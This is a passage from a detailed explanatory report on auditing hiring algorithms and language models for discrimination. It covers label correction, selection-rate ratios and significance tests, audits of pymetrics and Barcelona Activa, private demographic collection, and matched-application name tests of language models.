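Sengamedu and Pham (2023), in *FAIRLABEL*, argue that correcting old labels by hand is often impossible because it costs too much, the employer may no longer have the details behind each decision, and the experts may be biased too. Cost is less of an obstacle for an auditor, who needs to reassess only a sample. Some methods try to do without new labels altogether.

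Confident learning is a technique that lists records whose labels are improbable according to a model. In the running example, it finds none of the 200 wrong rejections, because the model has learned to predict them. If the recruiters had rejected only 10 of the 200 adequate women, the model would give every adequate woman a 95% chance of being hired, and the 10 rejections would stand out. The method therefore works best when the discrimination is occasional.

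Parikh and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in image segmentation, where a model learns to outline objects. Their evidence is not from hiring, and they created the errors themselves, which let them control how common the errors were. Using 30,000 pictures of faces, they shrank the outlines for a proportion of the women and left the men's outlines alone. The table compares two checks. The first uses only the altered outlines, as an auditor without correct labels would have to. The second compares the model's confident predictions for women with the correct outlines.

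| Women's outlines altered | Suspected errors for men and women, without correct outlines | Errors for women, using correct outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| 75% | 6.2% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 3.1% | 18.4% |

The first check worked well up to the halfway point. It also identified the right group, as suspected errors rose from 3.1% to 15.0% among women but stayed around 3% among men. After that, the check gave a weaker warning even as the model's real errors grew. Once every woman's outline had been altered, the model had learned that women's faces have smaller outlines, so few labels conflicted with its predictions.

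Correcting the model did not improve its results on the altered outlines either. With half of the women's outlines altered, one correction reduced the true gap in accuracy between men and women from 5.5 percentage points to 0.5, but the gap measured against the altered outlines rose from 11.5 points to 12.0. In a smaller experiment, further training on a set of correctly outlined images cut the true gap from 10.7 points to 0.5. The paper gives the size of that set as both 200 and 1,000 images, but either is much smaller than the 8,000 used for the original training.

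Sengamedu and Pham use a different approach that can detect systematic errors. They train a model only on the favoured group and apply it to the other group. If it predicts a favourable label for someone whose recorded label is unfavourable, they change the label. In the running example, a model trained on the men would pick out exactly the 200 adequate women. On artificial data with known errors, they report that 86.7% of their corrections were right, compared with 71.9% for a model trained on both groups.

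This method assumes that the recruiters treated the favoured group correctly. Sengamedu and Pham also describe an optional reverse step, which trains a model on the disfavoured group and uses it to withdraw favourable labels from the favoured group. In the running example, that model would accept only strong applicants, so it would treat the favourable labels of the 200 adequate men as mistakes. The two steps apply different hiring standards, and the hiring decisions can't show which is right. Blind assessors could determine this by judging whether adequate applicants can do the job.

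The method can also be circular. Sengamedu and Pham suggest setting the cut-off for changing labels so that both groups have similar rates of favourable labels. That may be reasonable for a vendor repairing its data, but an auditor who did the same could not then use the number of changed labels as evidence of discrimination, because the cut-off was chosen to make the rates similar.

### What reassessment can miss

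If the new assessors share the recruiters' preference and can tell which applicants are women, they will confirm all 200 wrong rejections. The auditor will find no disagreement for either sex, just as if the recruiters had been fair. Choosing assessors from outside the company may help, but outsiders can hold the same stereotypes.

Using several measures offers some protection against bias in any one of them. In their playbook, Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that even medical measures can be biased, since a hospital can record blood pressure only for patients who turn up. They recommend checking a model against as many measures as possible. A hiring auditor could combine blind ratings with a practical test that has a fixed marking scheme. If both suggest that the recruiters rejected able women, the finding is less likely to be due to a prejudice shared by the assessors.

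The assessors may also know less than the recruiters did. If some of the rejected women had interviewed badly, assessors who read only their résumés might wrongly judge them able. Comparing them with rejected men helps, but only if interviews changed recruiters' minds about men and women equally often. Even an accurate reading of a file is a judgment of how an applicant would have performed, and observing their performance would require hiring them.

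A harder problem is that a résumé reflects the opportunities a person has had. Suppose other employers had turned some women away from jobs where they would have learned the work. Fair assessors would correctly judge them less prepared, agree with the recruiters and report no bias. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (2022) shows that even a small difference of this kind can have large effects when many people compete for one job. Its model of hiring ignores group membership and gives applicants with identical qualifications the same score, but choosing the highest scores still disadvantages one group if qualifications are correlated with group.

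For example, suppose men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If half of the men pass the cutoff, 42% of the women do. If the employer raises the cutoff until only 1% of the men pass, about 0.6% of the women do, and women's chances of passing fall from 84% of men's to 58%.

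## Comparing selection rates by job, stage and group

An audit can compare selection rates using only each applicant's group and result, without the new assessors and original files needed to reassess old applications. The comparison doesn't use the labels, so biased labels can't hide a gap between groups.

The model in the running example selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women, so its impact ratio is 0.5, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. This model matched the recruiters' records perfectly. The unbiased model matched those records less closely, but its impact ratio is 1.

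### Ruling out chance

The four-fifths rule comes from US guidelines issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against employment discrimination, has approved their repeal, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). Auditors can still use the rule as a statistical convention. Under the guidelines, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), a gap too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms".

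Bommasani and colleagues count a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is also too large to be a plausible accident. For the second condition they use a two-proportion z-test:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ is the selection rate of the group with the highest rate, s₂ is the rate of the group being compared with it, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each, and p is the share selected in the two groups combined. If selection were unrelated to group, z would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. In the running example p is 0.3 and z is about 9.8, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

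The two conditions fail in opposite circumstances, as some invented figures show.

| Applicants in each group | Selection rates | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% and 20% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 40% and 20% | 0.5 | 9.8 |
| 100,000 | 40% and 39% | 0.98 | 4.6 |

In the first row, the ratio is alarming but depends on two people. If everyone in two groups of 30 has a 40% chance of selection, one group's ratio will still fall below 0.8 about 47% of the time. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of decisions by AI agents, makes the same point about its ratio of 0.774, which came from 24 invented profiles. In the last row, the gap is trivial but easily reaches statistical significance on the z-test. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) has samples in the thousands, so it relies on the ratio to avoid this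 problem.

If a job has too few applicants for a reliable test, the 1978 guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure used in similar circumstances elsewhere.

### Choosing what to compare

An auditor also has to decide which applicants to include in the same calculation. Suppose the vendor in the running example has a second client with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, where its model recommends 20% of the men and 40% of the women. Across both jobs, the vendor recommends 30% of each sex, so the pooled ratio is 1 even though the ratio for each job is 0.5.

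Pooling can also produce a gap that exists in neither job:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 400 of 800 | 100 of 200 | 1 |
| Job B | 20 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 1 |
| Both jobs | 420 of 1,000 | 180 of 1,000 | 0.43 |

Here each job's model treats men and women alike, but most of the women applied for the job that is harder to get. The pooled figure might be a reason to ask why they did, but it does not show that either model favours men. The natural unit of comparison is therefore a single job, where applicants compete under the same model and threshold.

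Selection rates also need to be compared at each stage, because the ratios multiply across stages. If women's chances of passing each of four stages are 90% of men's, every stage meets the four-fifths rule, but women's chances of passing all four are 66% of men's. A later stage can also hide a disparity at an earlier one. Suppose the hypothetical employer interviews all 200 women its model recommends but only half of the 400 men. It then interviews 20% of each sex, but the model still rejects 200 women who could do the job.

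An auditor who breaks the figures down by job, stage and group may end up with hundreds of tests. If 1,000 jobs had no bias, about 50 would still have a z above 1.96 or below −1.96. Bommasani and colleagues correct for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each job, the auditor first converts z into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. The auditor then ranks the m jobs from the smallest p-value to the largest and gives the job in position k a limit of 0.05 × k ÷ m. The auditor finds the last job on the list whose p-value is within its limit, and counts that job and every job before it as significant.

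With five jobs, for example, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.6, the first three jobs are significant. The fourth would be significant in an ordinary test at 0.05 but exceeds its limit of 0.04. On average, at most about 5% of the jobs on the final list are false alarms. The correction also removes some real gaps from the list, so an auditor should keep the uncorrected list as well.

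### Four million applications at pymetrics

Bommasani and colleagues applied this procedure to 4.2 million applications that pymetrics screened between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics trained its models on data from each employer's current staff, but it also tried to remove bias from every model. Outside researchers funded by pymetrics had inspected seven models and confirmed that their training included a constraint against adverse impact.

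The pooled figures suggest that this worked. The model recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the other groups fell in between. The vendor's researchers had previously published aggregate results of this kind and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny. The results were different when Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately. The table gives their results after the correction for multiple comparisons.

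| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the figure for positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%.

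In the last column, 25.9% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to positions with adverse impact, not the share that the models wrongly rejected. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, incorrectly describes it as a share of people. The paper reports that 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one such position. If the models had recommended Black applicants for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications to those positions would have gone through.

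That shortfall averages 29 percentage points in the affected positions, but they received only about a quarter of Black applicants' applications, so it falls to about 7 points when all their applications are pooled. This dilution helps to explain why pooling hid the problem. In Dunham's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, describes a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Pooling would make those gaps cancel out. At pymetrics, dilution probably mattered more than cancellation, since hardly any positions had adverse impact against White applicants.

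Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the gaps too. For Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio was 0.81, just inside the limit, but 16.7% of those positions had adverse impact.

An audit by sex alone would have found adverse impact against women in only 1.8% of positions and against men in 0.1%. When the researchers grouped applicants by both race and sex, they found that 43.8% of Black women's applications and 35.4% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group, compared with 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Part of the increase may come from the method, because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate, which random variation tends to inflate more when there are more groups.

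The researchers do not yet know why the models produced these gaps, according to Stanford University (2026). The employees used as positive examples may have come mostly from certain groups, or the applicants for a particular job may have differed from the people on whom pymetrics checked its model. The data don't measure how well anyone would have done the job, so they can't show how many rejections were mistakes. Models that read résumés might also behave differently from models based on games. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment for *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

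### Rejection by every employer

Some people in the same data applied to several positions. Of those who made four applications, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average across all applications, only about 3% would have been rejected all four times. Of the 522 people who made ten applications, 4% received no recommendation. That is only about 21 people, but at every number of applications they examined, Bommasani and colleagues found more people with no recommendation than expected by chance.

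The vendor's methods made such repetition likely. The vendor stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, and all its positions shared 12 games. In 42 cases, different employers used the same model, so a second application would produce the same result as the first.

But some repetition would occur even without a shared vendor, because a weak applicant tends to fail everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues compare their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, in which applicants were rejected by every company about as often as chance predicts. This comparison is limited because the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, so none were weak enough to fail everywhere. The pymetrics data can't separate the effect of sharing a vendor from the effect of real differences between applicants.

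The researchers also asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants, and obtained results for 939 people. The person with the fewest recommendations received 52. In a simulation limited to jobs that each person might plausibly consider, however, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of receiving no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

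Shared models matter for self-confirming bias because a rejected applicant can sometimes prove an employer wrong by succeeding at another company. If both companies reject her on the same game results, neither gets that evidence.

### Barcelona's employment service

A second audit shows how much the choice of stage matters. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines Barcelona Activa, a city agency that finds candidates for employers. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform, TalentClue, and draw up shortlists by hand. The data cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas.ai, which carried out the audit, and the paper recommends continuous monitoring with support from outside evaluators, a service such firms could sell.

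Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's chances of being hired were about 93% of men's. Shortlisting looked different:

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
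| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points from matching to shortlisting.

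These gaps don't show what caused them. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used, and the company did not disclose how it matches or ranks people. The audit also had no data on candidates' qualifications, skills or experience. Its significance tests may also overstate the evidence, because they treat each pairing as a separate case even though one candidate can appear in many pairings.

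People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the data contain virtually none of them. The agency may not have reached them, or someone may have removed them from the file. The audit found the gap by comparing the registered candidates with official labour statistics. Selection rates can't reveal it, because they are calculated only from people who applied.

The gap in shortlisting between men and women narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's chances would have cut the gap only to about 3.3 points, so women's chances relative to men's seem to have improved. Galdón-Clavell cautions that the change might reflect tougher competition for vacancies rather than fairer treatment. Auditors would have reached different conclusions in 2017 and 2022 even though nobody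 is known to have deliberately changed the system, which is a good reason to repeat the calculation regularly.

### Missing demographic data

Calculating a group's selection rate requires knowing who belongs to it. In the pymetrics data, 60% of applicants had no recorded race, partly because employers could stop the vendor from asking. In Barcelona, 24% of the records did not list gender.

The 1978 guidelines told employers to keep records showing the impact of their selection procedures, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Information on impact* (2024). In December 2026 the EEOC voted to drop a 60-year-old requirement that tens of thousands of companies report the demographics of their workforce, according to the Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Those reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not be used to calculate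 selection rates, but they gave outsiders some idea of whom a company employed.

Missing answers distort the comparison most when they depend on whether the applicant was selected. Suppose that in the running example all 200 selected women state their sex but only half of the 800 rejected women do, while selected and rejected men answer at the same rate. The auditor sees 200 selected women out of 600, a rate of 33%. The impact ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the model passes the four-fifths rule.

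An auditor might instead guess people's sex from their names, but wrong guesses also shrink the apparent gap. If the guesses are wrong for 10% of men and 10% of women, the apparent selection rates are 38% and 22%, and the ratio is 0.58. Bommasani and colleagues, who had no names, left out people who had not stated their race and positions where fewer than 30 people had. They expect their figures to understate the total adverse impact as a result.

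Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to test whether hiding some or all of the race and sex labels during training changed which of several methods an audit recommended for making a model fairer. The recommendation changed in 37% of comparisons, but it also changed in 54% of comparisons between two runs that had every label and differed only in their random starting point and sample. An auditor who reported only the first figure would have blamed missing data for what may have been random variation between runs. Tomar used the full labels to measure the gaps between groups, so the result does not show that missing labels are harmless when an auditor calculates selection rates.

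Applicants may have good reason not to tell an employer their ethnicity or sexual orientation, and European data protection law generally prohibits employers from processing such information. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, propose a way to calculate group rates without showing anyone an individual's answer:

1. After the hiring decision, an independent organisation invites the applicant to state their group, which it converts into a code number, such as 2.
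2. It adds a random number, such as 57, and sends the total, 59, to the employer. It keeps −57 for itself and deletes the original answer.
3. Neither 59 nor −57 reveals anything alone. The two organisations' computers use a cryptographic method called multi-party computation to work out each group's selection rate from both sets of numbers, without revealing any individual code.
4. Applicants who decline to answer get a dummy code, so the employer can't tell who took part.

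He and colleagues built a demonstrator with InfoJobs, a job platform where some of them work. It processed 1.8 million applications in about 46 minutes. It used only age and gender, which candidates had already volunteered, and InfoJobs itself acted as the independent organisation. The trial therefore showed that the calculation is practical, but not that applicants would trust an outside body with more sensitive information.

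Asking after the decision protects applicants from retaliation, but it also makes their answers more likely to depend on the result, as in the example of the rejected women. He and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the outcome affects people's willingness to answer. They suggest statistical corrections for this and a margin of error around each rate, although that margin covers only chance, not bias from who responds.

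Privacy can also conflict with the need to examine each job separately. If a job has one successful applicant and the published figures show that only one ethnic group has a selection rate above zero, anyone can work out that person's ethnicity. Combining jobs prevents this but can hide gaps between groups. The InfoJobs dashboard shows results for single vacancies, job titles, companies and the whole platform, and He et al. recommend publishing two averages, one that gives large units more weight and one that weights all units equally. If one large employer treats two groups alike and several small ones do not, the equally weighted average will show more of the gap.

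### What a ratio leaves open

A low ratio can have a job-related cause. Suppose 400 of the male applicants but only 200 of the women could do a job. A model that made no mistakes would recommend exactly those people, and its ratio would be 0.5, the same as the biased model's in the running example. He et al. note that under European law a practice that disadvantages a group may still be lawful if it is justified and proportionate, and that a fairness metric alone can't determine whether it is.

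An auditor can better judge whether bias explains a gap in selection rates by comparing people with similar qualifications. In the running example, the model recommends the adequate men but not the adequate women, so ability does not explain the gap. But this comparison depends on an accurate measure of ability. If the recruiters had rated adequate women as unable and the auditor used those ratings, men and women with the same rating would have the same chance of being recommended, and the gap would seem justified.

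The ratio of selection rates can also improve without any benefit to the disfavoured group. The hypothetical employer could reach a ratio of 1 by rejecting the 200 adequate men. Tomar found a similar problem with a method that sets a separate threshold for each group to equalise error rates. On average, the method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both for the whole population and for whichever combination of race and sex the model served worst.

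Discouraging applicants can have the same effect. If 500 of the 800 women the model would reject stop applying, the model selects 200 of the remaining 500, or 40%, and the ratio rises to 1. The 1978 guidelines address this by allowing smaller gaps to count as adverse impact when an employer's actions have disproportionately discouraged applicants from one group.

Even a selection-rate ratio of 1 among a full set of applicants does not mean that a model chooses well within each group. Suppose a vendor, told to equalise its selection rates, recommends the 400 able men and 400 randomly chosen women. Only about 160 of those women could do the job, so the model would miss about 240 able women. If the employer hired everyone recommended, all the men would succeed and most of the women would fail, and a model later trained on that record would learn to give women lower scores.

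## Testing with matched applications

A gap in selection rates may reflect bias or a real difference between the applicants. To rule out real differences, an auditor can run a matched-application test, submitting applications that differ in only one attribute, such as the name, and comparing the results. Like a comparison of selection rates, the test doesn't use the employer's labels. The auditor only needs to be able to submit applications and see the decisions.

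### Field experiments on employers

Economists tested human recruiters this way long before anyone tested software. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. Résumés with distinctively white names, such as Emily and Greg, received 50% more callbacks than equivalent ones with distinctively Black names, such as Lakisha and Jamal.

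Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 companies. Bommasani and colleagues compared their pymetrics results with this experiment. Kline's team aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, so that one manager or office could not determine a company's result. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, usually a day or two apart to avoid detection. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The two applications also differed in schools, work histories and résumé layouts, but the team assigned these at random so that the differences balanced out over thousands of applications.

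A name can suggest family income or education as well as race. Kline and colleagues therefore used 19 first names for each combination of race and sex, paired with surnames to make about 500 full names per group. They counted a name as racially distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race. Within each group, employers' response rates did not differ significantly between first names. This suggests that employers were reacting to race and sex, not to the associations of particular names.

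Employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names within 30 days and 23% of those with Black names. The gap varied widely between companies. The researchers identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

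The experiment doesn't show why employers treated the names differently. Some may have been prejudiced, and others may have treated the name as a clue to productivity. Kline and colleagues argue that American courts would probably see the second explanation as a pretext for illegal discrimination. They also warn that such tests can miss bias that appears only later in the hiring process, or among applicants who are more or less qualified than the invented ones.

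### Testing software

Software makes the method cheaper and more exact, because an auditor can submit the same résumé twice and change nothing but the name. The test has four steps:

1. Collect real job postings and find or write résumés that suit them.
2. Make two versions of each résumé that differ in one attribute.
3. Submit both versions to the model with the same settings.
4. Count the pairs in which only one version passes, and note which one.

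Suppose only the first version passes in b pairs and only the second in c pairs, out of n pairs in total. Then

gap in selection rates = (b − c) ÷ n

McNemar statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

If the attribute made no difference, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Pairs in which both versions pass or both fail don't affect the statistic.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, the source of the earlier gender results, applied this test to race. GPT-3.5-turbo evaluated 24,024 pairs of applications. It advanced only the applicant with a White-coded name in 953 pairs and only the one with a Black-coded name in 443. The gap is 2.1 percentage points, and the test statistic of 186 means it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

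The test needs many pairs because the model treated both applicants alike in 94% of them. With 100 pairs, an auditor would expect only about six to differ, perhaps four in one direction and two in the other, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 pairs, the expected split is about 40 to 18, which would usually be enough to detect a gap of this size, though smaller gaps need more pairs.

The researchers used four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings. Realistic material can matter as much as the number of pairs. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions not to discriminate stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

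### Names and proxies in the running example

Suppose an auditor gives each of the hypothetical employer's 2,000 applicants a first name typical of the other sex. No decision changes, because the model uses only the ability score and the women's society entry. The auditor then restores the names and changes only the society entry, removing it from the women's résumés and adding it to the men's.

| Applicants | Society entry | Original decision | New decision |
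|---|---|---|---|
| 200 adequate women | Removed | Reject | Recommend |
| 200 adequate men | Added | Recommend | Reject |
| 400 strong men and women | Removed or added | Recommend | Recommend |
| 1,200 men and women unable to do the job | Removed or added | Reject | Reject |

The change reverses 400 of the 2,000 decisions, and in every case the version with the entry does worse.

The name test correctly showed that the model does not respond to first names, but the model could still treat men and women differently because the society entry is a proxy for sex. A model that never reads names will always pass a name test, so the result is more informative for software that reads the whole résumé.

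The test applicants should also include people close to the point where the decision changes. If the auditor had used only strong applicants, even the society test would have found nothing, because they would have passed both of the model's thresholds. Even with borderline applicants, the test shows only that the model has two thresholds, not which one is right.

### Searching for decisions that would flip

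An auditor can also run the test on real applicants, which identifies the individual decisions that depended on a protected characteristic. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes changing each applicant's sex, race and known proxies to values that represent the favoured group, then scoring the applicant again:

shift = original score − score after the change

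The method flags a decision if the change moves the score across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the change raises two applicants' scores by 8 points each. An applicant who goes from 45 to 53 gets a different decision, but one who goes from 20 to 28 does not.

An earlier version of Barach's method ignored the threshold and measured how much of a score came from protected features. On census data about income, it identified the decisions that would flip with an AUC of 0.265, which is worse than guessing. Using the size of the shift instead gave an AUC of 0.963. With the new method, an auditor who reviewed 5% of decisions could find 55% of the people whose rejection would flip, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership. But Barach defines a biased decision as one that flips under this procedure, so these figures measure how efficiently the method finds flips, not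 whether it finds every kind of bias. The tests used data on income and criminal risk, not hiring.

In the running example, the method would flag exactly the 200 adequate women if the auditor listed the society entry as a proxy, but nobody if the list contained only sex and first name. Barach acknowledges that proxies missing from the list escape detection. An auditor who doesn't know the proxies could change every résumé entry in turn and check whether the entries that flip decisions are more common in one group. But this could fail if the model combines many weak clues, none of which is enough to change a decision on its own.

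Software that ranks applicants needs other measures, because an applicant's place on the shortlist also depends on everyone else's score. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 100 candidates for five jobs, then added signals of characteristics such as age, sex or disability. Most of the researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within the study's limits for every characteristic, but the measures of rank changes and ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One warning was for the neutral version, which had no added signal, so a warning is not always evidence of bias.

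Another risk is that a language model used to generate the résumés may make one version sound better qualified while adding the signal. The auditor would then mistake a difference in qualifications for bias.

### Which groups language models favour

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested fourteen language models released between May 2023 and April 2026 for racial bias. Each model received a job posting and a candidate profile and had to answer yes or no when asked whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

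| Result | Models | Size of gap |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured White-coded names | 1 (GPT-3.5-turbo) | 2.1 points |
| Favoured Black-coded names | 9 | 0.4 to 3.0 points |
| No significant gap | 4 | – |

Two of the nine gaps favouring Black-coded names, both about 0.4 points, are no longer significant after correcting for testing fourteen models. The largest of the nine was in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-coded names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap.

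The researchers suggest that the earliest model reproduced patterns in its training text, and that developers later overcorrected for such patterns before their corrections became more balanced. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023. They also used a single prompt, so the same models might behave differently in a commercial hiring product.

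An auditor could trace the hypothetical model's preference to one employer's file, but a general-purpose language model's preferences come from its developer's training. Castleman and colleagues suspect that many organisations use such models for hiring without adapting them. If so, employers with different histories could apply the same preference, and none would find its cause in their own records. The preference could also change when the developer releases a new version, so an employer would need to repeat the test after each update. An employer that trained a language model further on its own past decisions could end up with bias from both the developer's training and those decisions.

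### When the average gap is zero

The gap in selection rates depends on b − c, so it can be zero even when changing the name alters many decisions, if the changes cancel out. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in software that summarises résumés for decision-makers.

In one study, four language models wrote nearly one million summaries of artificial résumés. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two sexes and four racial or ethnic groups. The first three sentences of each summary described the applicant's experience, and the fourth assessed how well that experience suited the job.

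The factual sentences were largely the same for every name, but the wording of the assessment sometimes changed. In one application for a chief executive's job, the version with an Asian woman's name credited her with "the ability to direct staff", while the version with a Black man's name listed "staff management".

Two language models then rated the applicants' suitability from 1 to 10. If k of the eight versions reach the pass mark, one version passes and the other fails in k × (8 − k) of the 28 pairs. For example, if six pass and two fail, 12 pairs differ. The table gives the average share of differing pairs with a pass mark of 6, for summaries written by the language model Gemma.

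| What the rating model read | Rated by GPT-4o-mini | Rated by Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the assessment sentence | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The rating models consistently scored some groups higher than others when they read résumés. That pattern almost disappeared when they read only the assessment sentence, but more decisions depended on the name. An audit that compared group averages would have found little wrong in those ratings. Ratings based on the whole summary were about as stable as those based on the résumé, so the risk is greatest for applicants whose reader looks only at the assessment. The assessment might also influence human readers, since people tend to follow AI recommendations, but Nghiem and colleagues did not test this.

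Not all of the instability came from changing the name. The researchers ran every summary twice under the same name. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in the assessment, repeating the request with the same name did too. An auditor who didn't repeat the requests could mistake this ordinary variation for a response to the name.

### Choosing the better-qualified applicant

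A model that selected applicants at random would show no average gap in a name test but would be useless for hiring. Castleman and colleagues therefore used the pairs of résumés described earlier to test whether models recognise the better applicant. The résumés in each pair, based on 186 job descriptions, differed by one, two or three relevant qualifications. They also made pairs of equally qualified applicants with different signals of race and sex. The models could choose one applicant or decline to choose, and declining was the right answer when the applicants were equally qualified.

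| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Chose the better applicant, three apart | Declined to choose between equal applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |

The ranges cover résumés written by two language models, and the last column is for software engineering jobs. Llama 3.3 70B did well on equal pairs partly because it often declined to choose, even when one applicant was better. On real résumés from a Reddit forum, models chose the better applicant an average of 9 percentage points less often.

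When Castleman and colleagues made the models choose between equal applicants, the models selected White men least often. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. The researchers suspect an over-correction in training, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* suggests a similar explanation.

An auditor should break these results down by the better applicant's group. When an adequate man is paired with a woman who can't do the job, the hypothetical employer's model correctly selects the man. When an adequate woman is paired with a man who can't do the job, it rejects both. The model wrongly rejects the adequate woman even though it never selects the worse applicant.

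### More than one difference

Real applications can signal a person's sex in several ways at once. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymised résumés and made twelve versions of each, for men and women from six racial and ethnic groups. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men.

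The male and female versions had the same work history, education and skills, but different names, titles and pronouns. The researchers had also added stereotyped descriptions. In one example, they called the woman an "understanding" professional and a "people manager", and the man a "technical" professional and a "technical lead".

To separate these effects, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and combined each set of names, titles and pronouns with each set of descriptions. The table shows how much the male names, titles and pronouns raised the estimated salary, and how much the male descriptions did, when four of the models acted as an ordinary recruiter.

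| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4% (not significant) | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama | 1.3% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | 1.2% | 2.5% |

When the models acted as a senior expert, the name, title and pronouns had a significant effect on the salary estimate only in Llama, but the descriptions raised the estimate in all four models. An auditor who attributed the whole salary gap to the name would therefore have been wrong.

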